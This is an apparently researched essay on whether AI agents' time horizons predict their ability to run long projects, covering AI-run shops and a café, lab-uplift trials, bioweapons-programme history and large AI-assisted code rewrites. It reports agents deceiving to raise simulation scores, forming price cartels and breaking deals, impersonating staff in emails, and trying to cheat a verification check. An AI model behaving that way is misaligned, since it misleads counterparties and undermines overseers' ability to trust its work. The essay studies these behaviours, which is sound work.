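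The three "partly" entries leave out slow feedback. If a program doesn't work, the agent usually finds out within minutes of running it, whereas a bad menu shows up as a gradual fall in lunchtime customers, which could also be due to the weather.

Keeping records over months also depends on whether information survives from one session to the next, which a horizon doesn't measure. Chen and colleagues distinguish this from the number of steps a task requires and the amount of text a model can take in at once. The three can vary independently. An agent could finish a 30-hour programming task and still have no record the following week of the supplies it had ordered.

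### A simulated year of vending machines

Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that tests AI by having it run businesses, built the Vending-Bench simulation in which earlier models sometimes got stuck in loops. The current version tests nearly everything in the table. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the agent runs a vending-machine business for a simulated year, ordering stock, setting prices and bargaining with suppliers, some of whom try to exploit it. Deliveries arrive late or not at all, and customers demand refunds. The score is the money left at the end of the year, averaged over five runs.

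Each run starts with $500 and takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, according to TechFeed's summary of a July 2026 RuntimeWire article. Claude Opus 5 led the rankings at the time, with an average of $11,182. That is less than a fifth of the roughly $63,000 that Andon Labs estimates a good strategy would earn.

That comparison is harsher on Opus 5 than it looks, because the $63,000 was calculated by assuming earnings of about $206 a day for 302 days, not taken from a person playing the game. IntuitionLabs gives a human score of only $844 for the original version of the benchmark. The versions differ too much to compare the scores directly, but an ordinary person might well do worse than Opus 5.

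Andon Labs also runs a competitive version, in which several agents sell in the same place and can email, trade with and pay one another. In the July round, GPT-5.6 Sol finished with about $7,400, Opus 5 with $7,000 and Kimi K3 with $3,200. The agents knew that their rivals were AI systems, but not which models. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that the agents soon began coordinating prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and then sold below it. One model broke 11 agreements, another broke two and the third broke one. The agents could evidently negotiate, but a partner who relied on their promises would have lost money.

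Models can also raise their scores by behaving badly, which makes the score a poor measure of skill. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview all used deception to make more money. Andon Labs found no deception by the newer Opus 4.8, which also scored worse. Its lower score may therefore reflect greater honesty as much as weaker management. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) later reported that Claude Fable 5 had formed price cartels in nine of 12 runs.

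### Real shops

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude 3.7 Sonnet run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month (Anthropic, *Project Vend*, 2025). The agent lost money. Staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes well below cost, and at one point it claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (December 2025) describes a much better business. Newer models (Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5) ran machines in San Francisco, New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin had largely stopped. Anthropic had also given Claudius a customer database, a web browser, reminders, and an inventory list that showed what each item had cost. One of the most effective changes was requiring Claudius to look up prices and delivery times before quoting either. Its quotes became more realistic, with higher prices and longer waits.

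People still delivered the goods, stacked the shelves and approved every purchase. They also stepped in when Claudius had trouble with customers. When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire the employee as a security officer for $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. Wall Street Journal reporters testing a similar machine manipulated it into giving away its whole stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

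Andon Labs then moved on to ordinary shops with paying customers. The first, Andon Market in San Francisco, has a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Andon Labs gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a company card and told it to make a profit. Luna, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose the stock, set the prices and hired the staff. It also found painters online, briefed them by phone, paid them and left a review, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, which draws on a Bloomberg report. The shop soon lost about $13,000. Luna estimated that it needed about $500 a day in sales to break even, and rent alone is half of that.

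By August the shop had still not made a profit. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) describes how Luna handled an employee who arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it, and kept issuing warnings and arranging training. It recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to search its memory for its own rules and reconsider whether the worker was a good fit. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Another employee told Pirate Wires (2026) that it was the easiest job he had ever had.

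The second business, a café in Stockholm, opened in mid-April 2026, managed by an agent called Mona, which at first ran on Google's Gemini. Mona advertised for baristas, read applicants' CVs, interviewed them by phone and made offers without help (Fortune, 2026). It also arranged electricity and internet, opened accounts with wholesalers and got a permit for outdoor seating (Landymore, 2026, *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*). In its first weeks the café took in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget, though some of that went on one-off costs.

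Mona had the most trouble ordering supplies. It bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff and some days missed the deadline for ordering bread, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. It also ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove, according to an Andon Labs account quoted in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026). When the staff objected, Mona suggested cooking the eggs in the high-speed oven, where they would probably have exploded. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed the repeated orders on the model's limited context window, the amount of text it can process at once. Once an old order dropped out of that window, Mona could no longer take it into account when placing new ones.

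Mona had also run into problems during the set-up work. tportal's *Kafićem u Stockholmu upravlja AI* reports that Mona couldn't use Sweden's digital identity system, so it favoured suppliers that didn't require one. Mona signed a three-year electricity contract on that basis without comparing prices. It also emailed officials in the names of Andon Labs employees, promised to stop, and soon did it again in another colleague's name.

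Andon Labs later moved Mona to a newer OpenAI model. In November, Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026) described a nearly empty display case. Over the summer, Mona had seen unsold pastries being thrown away and had stopped ordering fresh food. The only food left was a wrapped chocolate ball that keeps at room temperature. Waste fell, but office workers and families who came in for lunch walked out again. Tuutti's *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (2026) reports that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many of those days running the model cost at least as much as the café took in.

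Luna and Mona did best at jobs with a clear end, such as hiring a barista or getting an internet connection, and worst at ongoing ones, such as enforcing a rule for months or noticing that last summer's decision was driving customers away. Xu and colleagues describe the same difference, and TH1.1 tests only jobs with a clear end.

However, the trials are weak evidence of what agents can't do. A better record of past orders might have prevented many of Mona's mistakes, just as a better inventory list helped Claudius. The trials also had no matched shop with a human manager, and many new cafés lose money in their first six months. The closest human comparison is a remark by Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, that a human boss would probably have fired the employee who was late much sooner.

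### Simulated offices and freelance projects

Two older benchmarks test office work more directly. TheAgentCompany, released in December 2024, places an agent in a simulated software company where it can message simulated colleagues. The best agent at the time completed 24% of the 175 tasks. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, uses 240 projects that professional freelancers had already completed, in a median time of about 11.5 hours. In October 2025 the best agent did acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects, and GPT-5 on 1.7%.

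METR's curve for GPT-5 implies roughly a 20 to 30% chance of success on an 11.5-hour software task, more than ten times its success rate on the freelance projects. Poor management probably explains little of that gap, because the client supplied the brief and the files, and the projects included video, architecture and game design, which are very different from METR's tasks. Much stronger models have appeared since, so neither benchmark's original scores describe agents in late 2026.

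### Does a longer horizon make a better manager?

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of just under an hour, yet it kept the office shop open for about a month. Its successors in the shop mostly avoided losses for months, with horizons shorter than the roughly five hours of Claude Opus 4.5, the longest METR had measured at the time. An agent therefore doesn't need a horizon of months to keep a small operation going for months. That weakens the argument that no agent can run a long programme until its horizon is equally long.

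This is possible because most decisions in a small shop are short. A Vending-Bench 2 run involves about 8 to 16 messages per simulated day. If a person could do each day's work in 15 minutes, the simulated year would take about 90 hours. METR would not count that as a 90-hour task if the days were independent, but they aren't fully, because stock, cash and suppliers' promises carry over. The task's length is somewhere between 15 minutes and 90 hours, which is too wide a range to compare with a horizon.

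There is too little data to say whether models with longer horizons manage operations better. Claudius improved when Anthropic switched to newer models, but at about the same time it got new tools and procedures, and the staff grew tired of tricking it. Mona's move to a newer model did not rescue the café. Opus 4.8 did worse than its predecessors in the simulation, though it may have cheated less. The two shops and the café differ in city, rent and products, so we can't rank the models that ran them by profit.

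A useful study would have a dozen models run the same business several times each, with the same tools, and compare their profits with their time horizons. Vending-Bench 2 already provides much of this, but TH1.1 can't give reliable figures above 16 hours, so the strongest models have no exact horizon to compare.

### Teams of agents

Cotra's extreme case avoids the need for a long horizon by having some agents manage and others do pieces of the work. Anthropic tried a small version of this in the second phase of Project Vend. It gave Claudius, the agent running the shop, a manager agent named Seymour Cash to set targets and stop the giveaways. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credits, each of which lost the shop all the revenue from a sale. Cash refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to be lenient with customers but approved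 about eight times as many. The two agents also spent some nights exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence".

Anthropic concluded that the shop may have become profitable despite its chief executive, Cash. Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots. Neither saw a problem with a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. A third agent, which designed and ordered custom merchandise, helped more than Cash's supervision did. Anthropic thinks this was partly because its role was clearly separate from Claudius's.

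Teams of agents can also act less safely than a single agent. Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found this in cooperative teams working on software and consulting tasks, whose members had each been through safety training individually. Much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists first studied in bystanders who each assume that somebody else will help. Agents in teams checked less and more often ignored problems or passed them on. Group chats and mutual criticism did not reliably help, but naming one agent as safety lead did, as did having a coordinator publish a safety specification.

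The study measured safety rather than project success, but diffusion of responsibility would probably harm both. A long project's chance of success depends heavily on how many failures somebody catches, so a team that checks less could lose much of what it gains by dividing the work. Naming a responsible agent is easy, though, and if that is enough to restore the checking, the problem comes from how people set up the team rather than from a lasting limit on what agents can do.

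Poor coordination may not be the main reason teams fail. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed team runs and traced 71 to mistakes in the team's plans or its knowledge of the task, and only 11 to mistakes in the messages, assignments and handovers between agents. Teams can also depend too much on their coordinator. In 26 of 58 runs of one system, the model provider's content filter shut down the coordinating agent, and the surrounding software then submitted a final answer that no agent had written.

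*Worse Together* (Paliskara and colleagues, 2026) found in four simulated settings that users sharing resources did worse as a group when each had a separate agent than when one agent served them all. Agents working for a single employer have less reason to compete, but giving each one its own target could recreate the problem. For example, if one agent in a café has to keep the shelves full and another has to cut waste, their targets may call for different pastry orders, and somebody has to choose between them.

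## Laboratory skill and organisation: trials and past weapons programmes

A weapons programme depends on laboratory work, which differs from software in ways that a time horizon doesn't capture. A biologist who changes how she feeds her cells may have to wait a week to find out whether they are growing better, however skilled she is.

Suppose a dairy needs 30 experiments to develop a better yoghurt culture. Each depends on the result of the last and takes a technician one day of work followed by six days of waiting. The project lasts 30 weeks but counts as only 240 hours on METR's scale. If an agent with perfect robots did all the work instantly, the project would still take nearly 26 weeks. The dairy could finish much sooner only by needing fewer rounds, either by choosing its experiments better or by running several at once, which would use up its supplies faster.

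Experiments also give less clear answers than software does. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* describes routine work in a wet lab (a laboratory that handles biological samples) as full of failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations. Tests built from the charts in published papers may miss these problems. If the dairy's new yoghurt fails to set, the cause may be the idea behind it, the procedure, an ingredient, an instrument or the analysis. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) lists telling such causes apart among the abilities an AI scientist should have. Checking each one may take a separate experiment and another week.

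Choosing experiments well would save a lot of time, but agents are not yet good at it. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave agents the records of 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics, up to the point where the laboratory had to choose its next step. It scored each agent's choice against 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on what the laboratory decided. The best two models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria. Agents interpreted earlier results well but rarely chose the right next experiment, although one-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge. The scoring may be harsh, since an agent can lose points for a sensible experiment that the laboratory did not choose. GPT-6 Astra typically took five minutes per decision and Opus 5.5 took 35, but this difference hardly matters when the experiment takes a week.

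People who work in research see AI helping less with lab experiments than with desk work. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT that reached this conclusion. R&D World's *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them* cites a spring 2026 survey of 300 industry leaders, in which 54% saw AI delivering value in regulatory paperwork and 1% in the wet lab. The published percentages add up to less than 100, so each leader may have picked only one use. If so, the 1% would mean only that almost nobody ranked the wet lab first, not that AI is useless there.

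### Eight weeks in a real laboratory

By early 2025, AI models were beating biologists on written tests. OpenAI's o3, whose time horizon METR put at about two hours, outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties (METR 2026). These tests didn't measure whether a novice could use such a model to do laboratory work they couldn't otherwise do. Active Site, a research group, tested this in the summer of 2025 with a trial that randomly assigned who got AI help.

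*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a trial with 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. Seventy-seven could use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 could use only the internet. The models ran without their usual safety classifiers, so blocked answers are unlikely to explain the outcome. Each participant had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, a total of 156 hours, which is almost a full working month on METR's scale.

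The participants attempted five tasks with harmless materials: pipetting accurately, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. They had goals but no instructions, and they had to pick what they needed from a stock list that included irrelevant items. They could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

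| Measure | With AI | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the three central tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Grew cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| Grew cells, regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 |
| Typical task, estimated from all the results | | | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

The three central tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Hardly anyone completed all three, and AI made no detectable difference. However, the uncertainty interval is wide, ranging from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to AI more than doubling it.

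AI appeared to help most with growing cells, which participants with AI managed about six days sooner. The difference in success rates fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance among all participants (P = 0.059) but met it among regular attenders (P = 0.025). Both tests were one-sided, meaning they tested only for a benefit from AI, and a two-sided test would have found weaker evidence. Excluding dropouts can also make the two groups less comparable. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps into which Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks, which is a more consistent sign of benefit.

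Hong and colleagues estimated the 1.42-fold effect in the table's last row by combining all the tasks in one statistical model. If the statistical model is right, AI from mid-2025 probably didn't multiply a novice's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by more than about 2.6. This upper bound is useful because METR's software tasks can't provide one for the strongest agents. However, Hong and colleagues designed the analysis after they saw how few people had finished, and it covers only novices and AI models from that summer.

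The trial was also too small for its main test, with about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the central tasks. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it, while a panel of experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. Both pairs of rates were far too high, but in each, AI slightly more than doubles the success rate, and the trial doesn't rule out an effect of that size. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the forecasters associated a fivefold effect in a future trial with a doubled likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

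Active Site supplied the laboratory, equipment and stock, and didn't ask anyone to join the tasks into one continuous project. So even the nine people who completed the central tasks didn't show that they could set up a laboratory or run a programme.

### Bad advice or unpractised hands

Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits the idea that people learn some laboratory skills better from a demonstration than from text. But more than half of the internet group learned to grow cells, a task experts had expected to be hard without a mentor. The group had more trouble assembling DNA. That task begins with choosing which pieces to use and how to join them, which a person can do entirely at a computer.

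Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) examined that decision in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* for SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND, a US policy research institute. In the AI group, 56 people had asked for the right pieces, but many had also asked for wrong ones, and their notebooks showed that only 29 had used a workable plan in their last attempt. Twelve people completed the task, or 41% of those 29. The original analysis had compared the 12 with all 56, a success rate of 21%, which made it seem that practical skill had stopped most of them.

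If all 60 people who asked for materials had followed a workable plan and succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who found the right plan may also have been better at lab work. Practical skill mattered too, since 17 of the 29 who followed a workable plan still failed. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models had often given wrong advice, and that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. The end of this task was also the only step where the internet group finished ahead. A repeat of the trial with current models could therefore find a larger effect, though nobody appears to have published one.

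An earlier, much smaller trial had results in the same direction. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, none with wet-lab experience, tried to get laboratory bacteria to produce a protein. The job took about three days, and the first two days generally ended with an overnight wait. Five people had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five had only the internet. Three of the five with AI succeeded on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without. If AI had no effect, a gap at least this large favouring the AI group would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

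After a second attempt, four people in the AI group had succeeded. The paper gives a total of three for the other group, but its counts add up to two. Experts also helped anyone who got stuck, so neither figure shows what novices could do alone. While preparing the trial, Romero-Severson and colleagues tried a version of ChatGPT that could use video and sound. Its instructions frequently included pressing a red button on equipment that didn't have one. The text model they chose instead seemed to avoid that problem, though its long answers slowed people down.

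Both trials recruited people with little or no hands-on laboratory experience. Half of Active Site's participants came from biological fields, but few had much experience of biology, and that experience made no detectable difference to how much AI helped them grow cells. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with university training in biology may still gain more than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. The review also contrasts the weak laboratory results with a study in which AI made novices about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends piloting trials with experts, and warns that nobody yet knows whether laboratory trials overstate or understate AI's effect outside the trials.

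### What automated laboratories have automated

Robots could in principle do the work that novices find hard. The largest published example connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to an automated laboratory in Boston that belongs to the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. The aim was to make a standard test protein more cheaply. Buntz (2026), in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* describe who did what:

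| Part of the work | Done by |
|---|---|
| Choosing the problem and the goal | People |
| Setting limits on the experiments | People |
| Designing each round of mixtures | GPT-5 |
| Checking that the robots could make them | Software |
| Mixing, moving and measuring | Robots |
| Preparing, loading and unloading supplies | People |
| Interpreting the results | GPT-5 |
| Improving two of the main ingredients | People |

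In six months the system tested more than 36,000 mixtures and cut the cost of the protein from $698 to $422 a gram. The biggest improvement came in the third round, just after GPT-5 gained access to the internet and data-analysis tools. People had improved the two ingredients at the same time, so nobody can say how much of the gain came from the model.

The project suited an AI model well because every experiment was of the same kind and the cost per gram gave a clear score, much as METR's programs do. The system ran only six rounds, averaging about 6,000 mixtures each. It saved time by running experiments side by side, which the dairy can do only if it knows in advance which cultures are worth trying.

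Other systems have similar limits. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* explains that they may choose experiments, but only from the kinds of action and measurement that people have specified. In a study of microscope work described in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), models that answered questions well were not reliably good at the laboratory work. The same review treats A-Lab, a robotic laboratory for new materials, as evidence that robots, databases and AI can work together. It doesn't rely on A-Lab's count of discoveries, because the project's authors revised those claims in January 2026.

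General-purpose robots are at an earlier stage. *LabVLA* (2026) tested a robot-control model mostly in simulation, with only four benchtop tasks on a real robot arm. It warns that real laboratories add drifting equipment, variable ingredients, contamination and failures that no benchmark includes. Testing agents against such surprises is difficult because simulators follow only the rules people wrote into them. *TwinLab-Bench* (2026) points out that only a real laboratory returns real results for any experiment an agent might design.

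The Ginkgo project shows that AI can at least direct thousands of experiments of one kind in a laboratory that people have built, stocked and connected to it. A weapons programme would need many kinds of work, and somebody would have to make the results of each fit the next.

### Why large programmes struggled

Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people learn by doing or from a mentor and find hard to write down. In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera includes the muscle memory needed for delicate laboratory procedures. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, gives an example from physics in Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*. During the Cold War, Soviet scientists reported such good measurements of sapphire quality that Western scientists suspected them of inventing the numbers. After the Soviet Union collapsed,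 a visiting scientist showed a British laboratory that the Soviets had greased the thread holding the sapphire with oil from their own skin instead of animal fat. Even after seeing this, the British team needed about a year to match the results.

She and a colleague interviewed scientists, technicians and managers from the former Soviet and US biological weapons programmes. Many of the scientists first told her that making such a weapon would be easy. When she asked them to go through every stage, they kept mentioning other specialists the project would need, and they became less sure.

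The Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people at its height and had a superpower's budget. At the other extreme was Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with a chemical weapon in 1995. Its biological work relied on a small group of members and the cult's considerable wealth. Secrecy makes exact spending uncertain in both cases, but the time each effort took and its outcome are clearer:

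| Effort | Expertise available | Time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet research institute founded in the 1970s | Leading university scientists, trained by weapons specialists from another site | About 5 years to learn the work | Became a core part of the programme |
| Soviet production site in Kazakhstan | Extensive written instructions, then a visiting team from the site that wrote them | 5 years | A weapon that differed from the original design |
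| US programme | Scientists from leading universities, with no weapons experience | About 20 years before they felt they knew enough | Limited success; ended in 1969 |
| Aum Shinrikyo | Little relevant experience | Several years in the early 1990s | No effective biological weapon |

Money and scientific talent evidently weren't enough. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that the main obstacles were tacit knowledge, adapting instructions to local conditions, and integration, which means making separate stages, skills and suppliers work together. Each stage needs different expertise, and a mistake in one can ruin the work from another. At times, both the US and Soviet programmes had contamination problems they couldn't overcome. In her 2014 book, *Barriers to Bioweapons*, the chapter on the Soviet programme is subtitled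 "failed integration", and the one on the US programme "scientific progress, operational failure".

Teams held some of the necessary knowledge collectively. A team that has worked together for years can do things that none of its members could fully explain, and much of that ability is lost when the team breaks up. Recruiting one talented scientist therefore may not give a programme the abilities of that scientist's old team.

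Secrecy makes all of this harder because managers of a hidden programme divide it into compartments to limit what anyone can give away, which also stops people from learning from one another. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's 2012 article of the same name finds that South Africa's programme and Aum Shinrikyo had the same organisational limits as the larger programmes, and argues that these limits hinder secret programmes more. In the interview she adds that groups that fail with one line of work often switch to another, hoping it will be easier. They then have to start learning again, because little of the expertise carries over.

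These cases are few, and all of them predate modern AI. We also can't tell from them exactly which shortcoming caused a delay. At the site in Kazakhstan, visitors from the original institute filled the gaps in the staff's knowledge. They may have passed on skills that nobody could have put into words, or facts missing from the instructions, which a good AI model might also have supplied. Adapting the process to the new site then took three more years of experiments and testing. An AI adviser might have reduced the number of experiments, but the staff would still have had to wait for results.

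### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in the RAND publication *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments create a false sense of security when they rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier. According to a summary in *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), they divide this skill, which supposedly can't be put into words, into separate abilities and argue that AI models can describe each of them. On this view, much of what people call tacit knowledge can be written down, but nobody has done so yet.

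Brent and McKelvey's strongest historical evidence is the case of a Norwegian extremist with no scientific training who carried out a demanding technical project alone. He learned mostly from the internet and had to choose between alternatives and solve unexpected problems. Brent and McKelvey also questioned three AI models from 2024 about a difficult laboratory project and judged the models' guidance accurate.

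The Norwegian case proves that a determined person can sometimes do without a mentor. It is little evidence of how often, because Brent and McKelvey chose it as an example of success, and many other attempts may have failed. His project was also chemical, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that living organisms are less predictable. The conversations with AI models show that a model can give good instructions, but nobody in that exercise had to follow them in a laboratory.

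Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that novices can't tell good instructions from bad ones, and that even perfect instructions don't give them the skill to adjust to local water, equipment and ingredients. Active Site's results partly support her, because many participants followed plans that couldn't have worked. But if newer models give the right plan, a novice has fewer errors to catch. Revill and Jefferson take a position between the two, arguing that information technology has partly eroded some kinds of tacit knowledge.

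Repeating the Active Site trial with 2026 models would help to settle this part of the dispute. Better advice should help many more people assemble DNA if wrong advice was the main obstacle, but it should make little difference if the obstacle was practical skill. The trial would still test separate tasks, so it would provide almost no evidence about integration, the other half of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument.

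If Brent and McKelvey are right, a short horizon measured on software offers little reassurance. A person who does the physical work and keeps track of the project may need the model only to answer one question at a time, which doesn't require a horizon of months. Even o3, with a horizon of about two hours, could outscore specialists on troubleshooting questions.

If Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is right, a long horizon is poor evidence that AI could run a weapons programme. An agent might complete software tasks that take a person six months without having to reconcile the work of two teams, replace a supplier or notice that a process that worked at one site is failing at another. These are problems of programme management, which TH1.1 mostly leaves out. In Andon Labs' shop and café, which were far simpler to run than a weapons programme, agents forgot their own rules and stuck to old decisions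 after conditions had changed.

Her argument would become less reassuring if agents learned to manage well, because she thinks poor management held back programmes that had plenty of money and scientists. The agents' scores on self-contained software tasks might not reflect this improvement.

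## When people direct the agents

The agents in Andon Labs' shop and café managed badly, but a person with a long project could do the managing themselves. When METR tests an agent, it sets a task and gives no help. A person working with the same agent can divide a project into pieces, check each piece, explain things that nobody has written down, and do any work that requires hands or talking to people. The project can then be longer than the agent's horizon, as long as each piece given to the agent fits within it.

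A short horizon is not an upper bound on harm. Even if no agent working alone can run a weapons programme while horizons are still hours or days, that doesn't limit what people could do with an agent's help. The harm depends on what people and agents can do together, which METR's figure doesn't measure.

Explaining a task's background to an agent can make it much more likely to succeed. METR's agents start every task without the knowledge that made insiders so much faster on METR's own code. Microsoft spent ten months trying a coding agent on the central code of .NET, a widely used software platform. According to daily.dev's summary of the results, proper set-up instructions raised the agent's success rate from 41.7% to about 71%. The agent probably also improved over those months, so the instructions may not account for the whole increase.

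### Bun in 11 days

Two software projects from 2026 went far beyond any measured horizon. The first was a rewrite of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, and Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, now works there. In May 2026 he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate Bun's 535,000 lines from the programming language Zig into Rust.

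Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, estimates that the rewrite would have taken three engineers who knew the code about a year. That is roughly 6,000 working hours, or 150 times the 40-hour horizon at the top of Todd's estimate for late 2026. Sumner works for the company that sells the model, and nobody can check his estimate, but even a tenth of it would be 15 times that horizon.

Sumner began by talking to Claude for about three hours about how to express Bun's Zig code in Rust, and Claude wrote up the discussion as a guide for the other agents. He tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. For each file, one copy of Claude wrote the translation, two more looked for faults, and another made the corrections. About 64 copies ran at once. When problems arose, Sumner changed the process and left the agents to fix the code. Two minutes into the full run, the agents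 were undoing one another's work, so he had the instructions changed to forbid the commands responsible. Later, when agents started writing long comments to excuse clumsy workarounds, he told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification.

According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the translation took about two days, and at that point none of it worked. Most of the remaining time went on repairs. Bun already had tests containing about a million individual checks, and because they were written in a third language, they could be run on both the old program and the new one. Two days after the first full test run, the number of failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23. By the eleventh day, every test passed.

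Dividing 6,000 hours by 1,448 files gives about four hours of human work per file, including the repairs, which is well within current horizons. The project therefore shows that a person with good tests can get thousands of hours of work out of agents with much shorter horizons, but it doesn't prove that Claude has a horizon that long. The model cost about $165,000 to run. At the $150 an hour that METR assumes in its cost comparisons, 6,000 hours of human work would cost $900,000.

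The tests missed some faults. Sumner lists 19 known errors that the old version didn't have, all since corrected. Most were in code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. According to Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust*, critics also complained that the developers had altered some tests so that the Rust version would pass. Sumner reports that nobody skipped or deleted a test, but that doesn't fully answer a complaint about altered tests.

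### GitHub's 800,000 lines

The second project was slower and more cautious. GitHub's Copilot agents depend on a program called a runtime, which manages their sessions, tools and calls to AI models. In about 14.5 weeks, agents led by the engineer Stephen Toub rewrote it as more than 800,000 lines of Rust, using roughly $120,000 worth of AI. In *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026), Toub writes that nobody could have afforded a rewrite of this size before agents. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) adds that GitHub made the change in 128 instalments, with automated tests and human review, and kept releasing new versions throughout.

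GitHub advertised the project as the work of one engineer and a team of agents. Jovanović (2026) argues in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* that this is true only in a narrow sense, because Toub's colleagues reviewed the work and built the parts that connect the runtime to other software. Jovanović also notes that no human read all 800,000 lines. At 500 lines an hour, one reader would have needed 1,600 hours, nearly three times the working hours in 14.5 weeks, so tests had to do much of the checking.

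### What made these projects possible

Both projects were ports, in which the agents translated a program that already worked. Danjou, in *I Shipped a Rust Binary. I Can't Write Rust*, explains that this is much easier than starting afresh because an old program contains years of decisions about odd cases that users ran into. A port keeps those decisions and the tests that protect them. His company moved a smaller program to Rust in more than forty instalments, although he can't write the language.

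Maurice Heumann, a developer, set several agents to reconstruct the source code of a 2009 video game from the finished game alone, at first without a good test of their work. Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* reports that the first month's code was very readable but wrong, with some of the logic invented and other parts left out. A reviewing agent let the errors through because it had no objective standard to apply and accepted the other agents' comments justifying their changes. Heumann then added an automatic comparison of each rebuilt function with the original game. The agents at first tried to cheat it, but after three months they had rebuilt 99% of the functions, and 83% matched exactly.

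The first month's work could not be salvaged, and trying to repair it took longer than starting again would have. Although Heumann was a capable developer supervising agents in his own field, he took weeks to discover that they were failing.

Agents do worse when there is no original to copy. Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, had agents write a web browser, and they produced more than a million lines of code in about six days. The browser could display Google's home page, but with many bugs. *Cursor is using AI to build the next Cursor* (Buntz, 2026) quotes a developer of an established browser engine who called the result "a uniquely bad design" and wanted people involved at every level.

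With enough skilled people, though, a team can use agents to build something new and good. In five months, seven engineers at Anthropic designed a system for storing the company's code, built it and several related tools, and moved everyone onto it. Second Thoughts' *Anthropic's Scion* compares this with a similar project at Google that took a larger team more than four years, though Google's problem was harder. Seven people working for five months is almost 6,000 hours of human work, so the agents were far from running the project alone.

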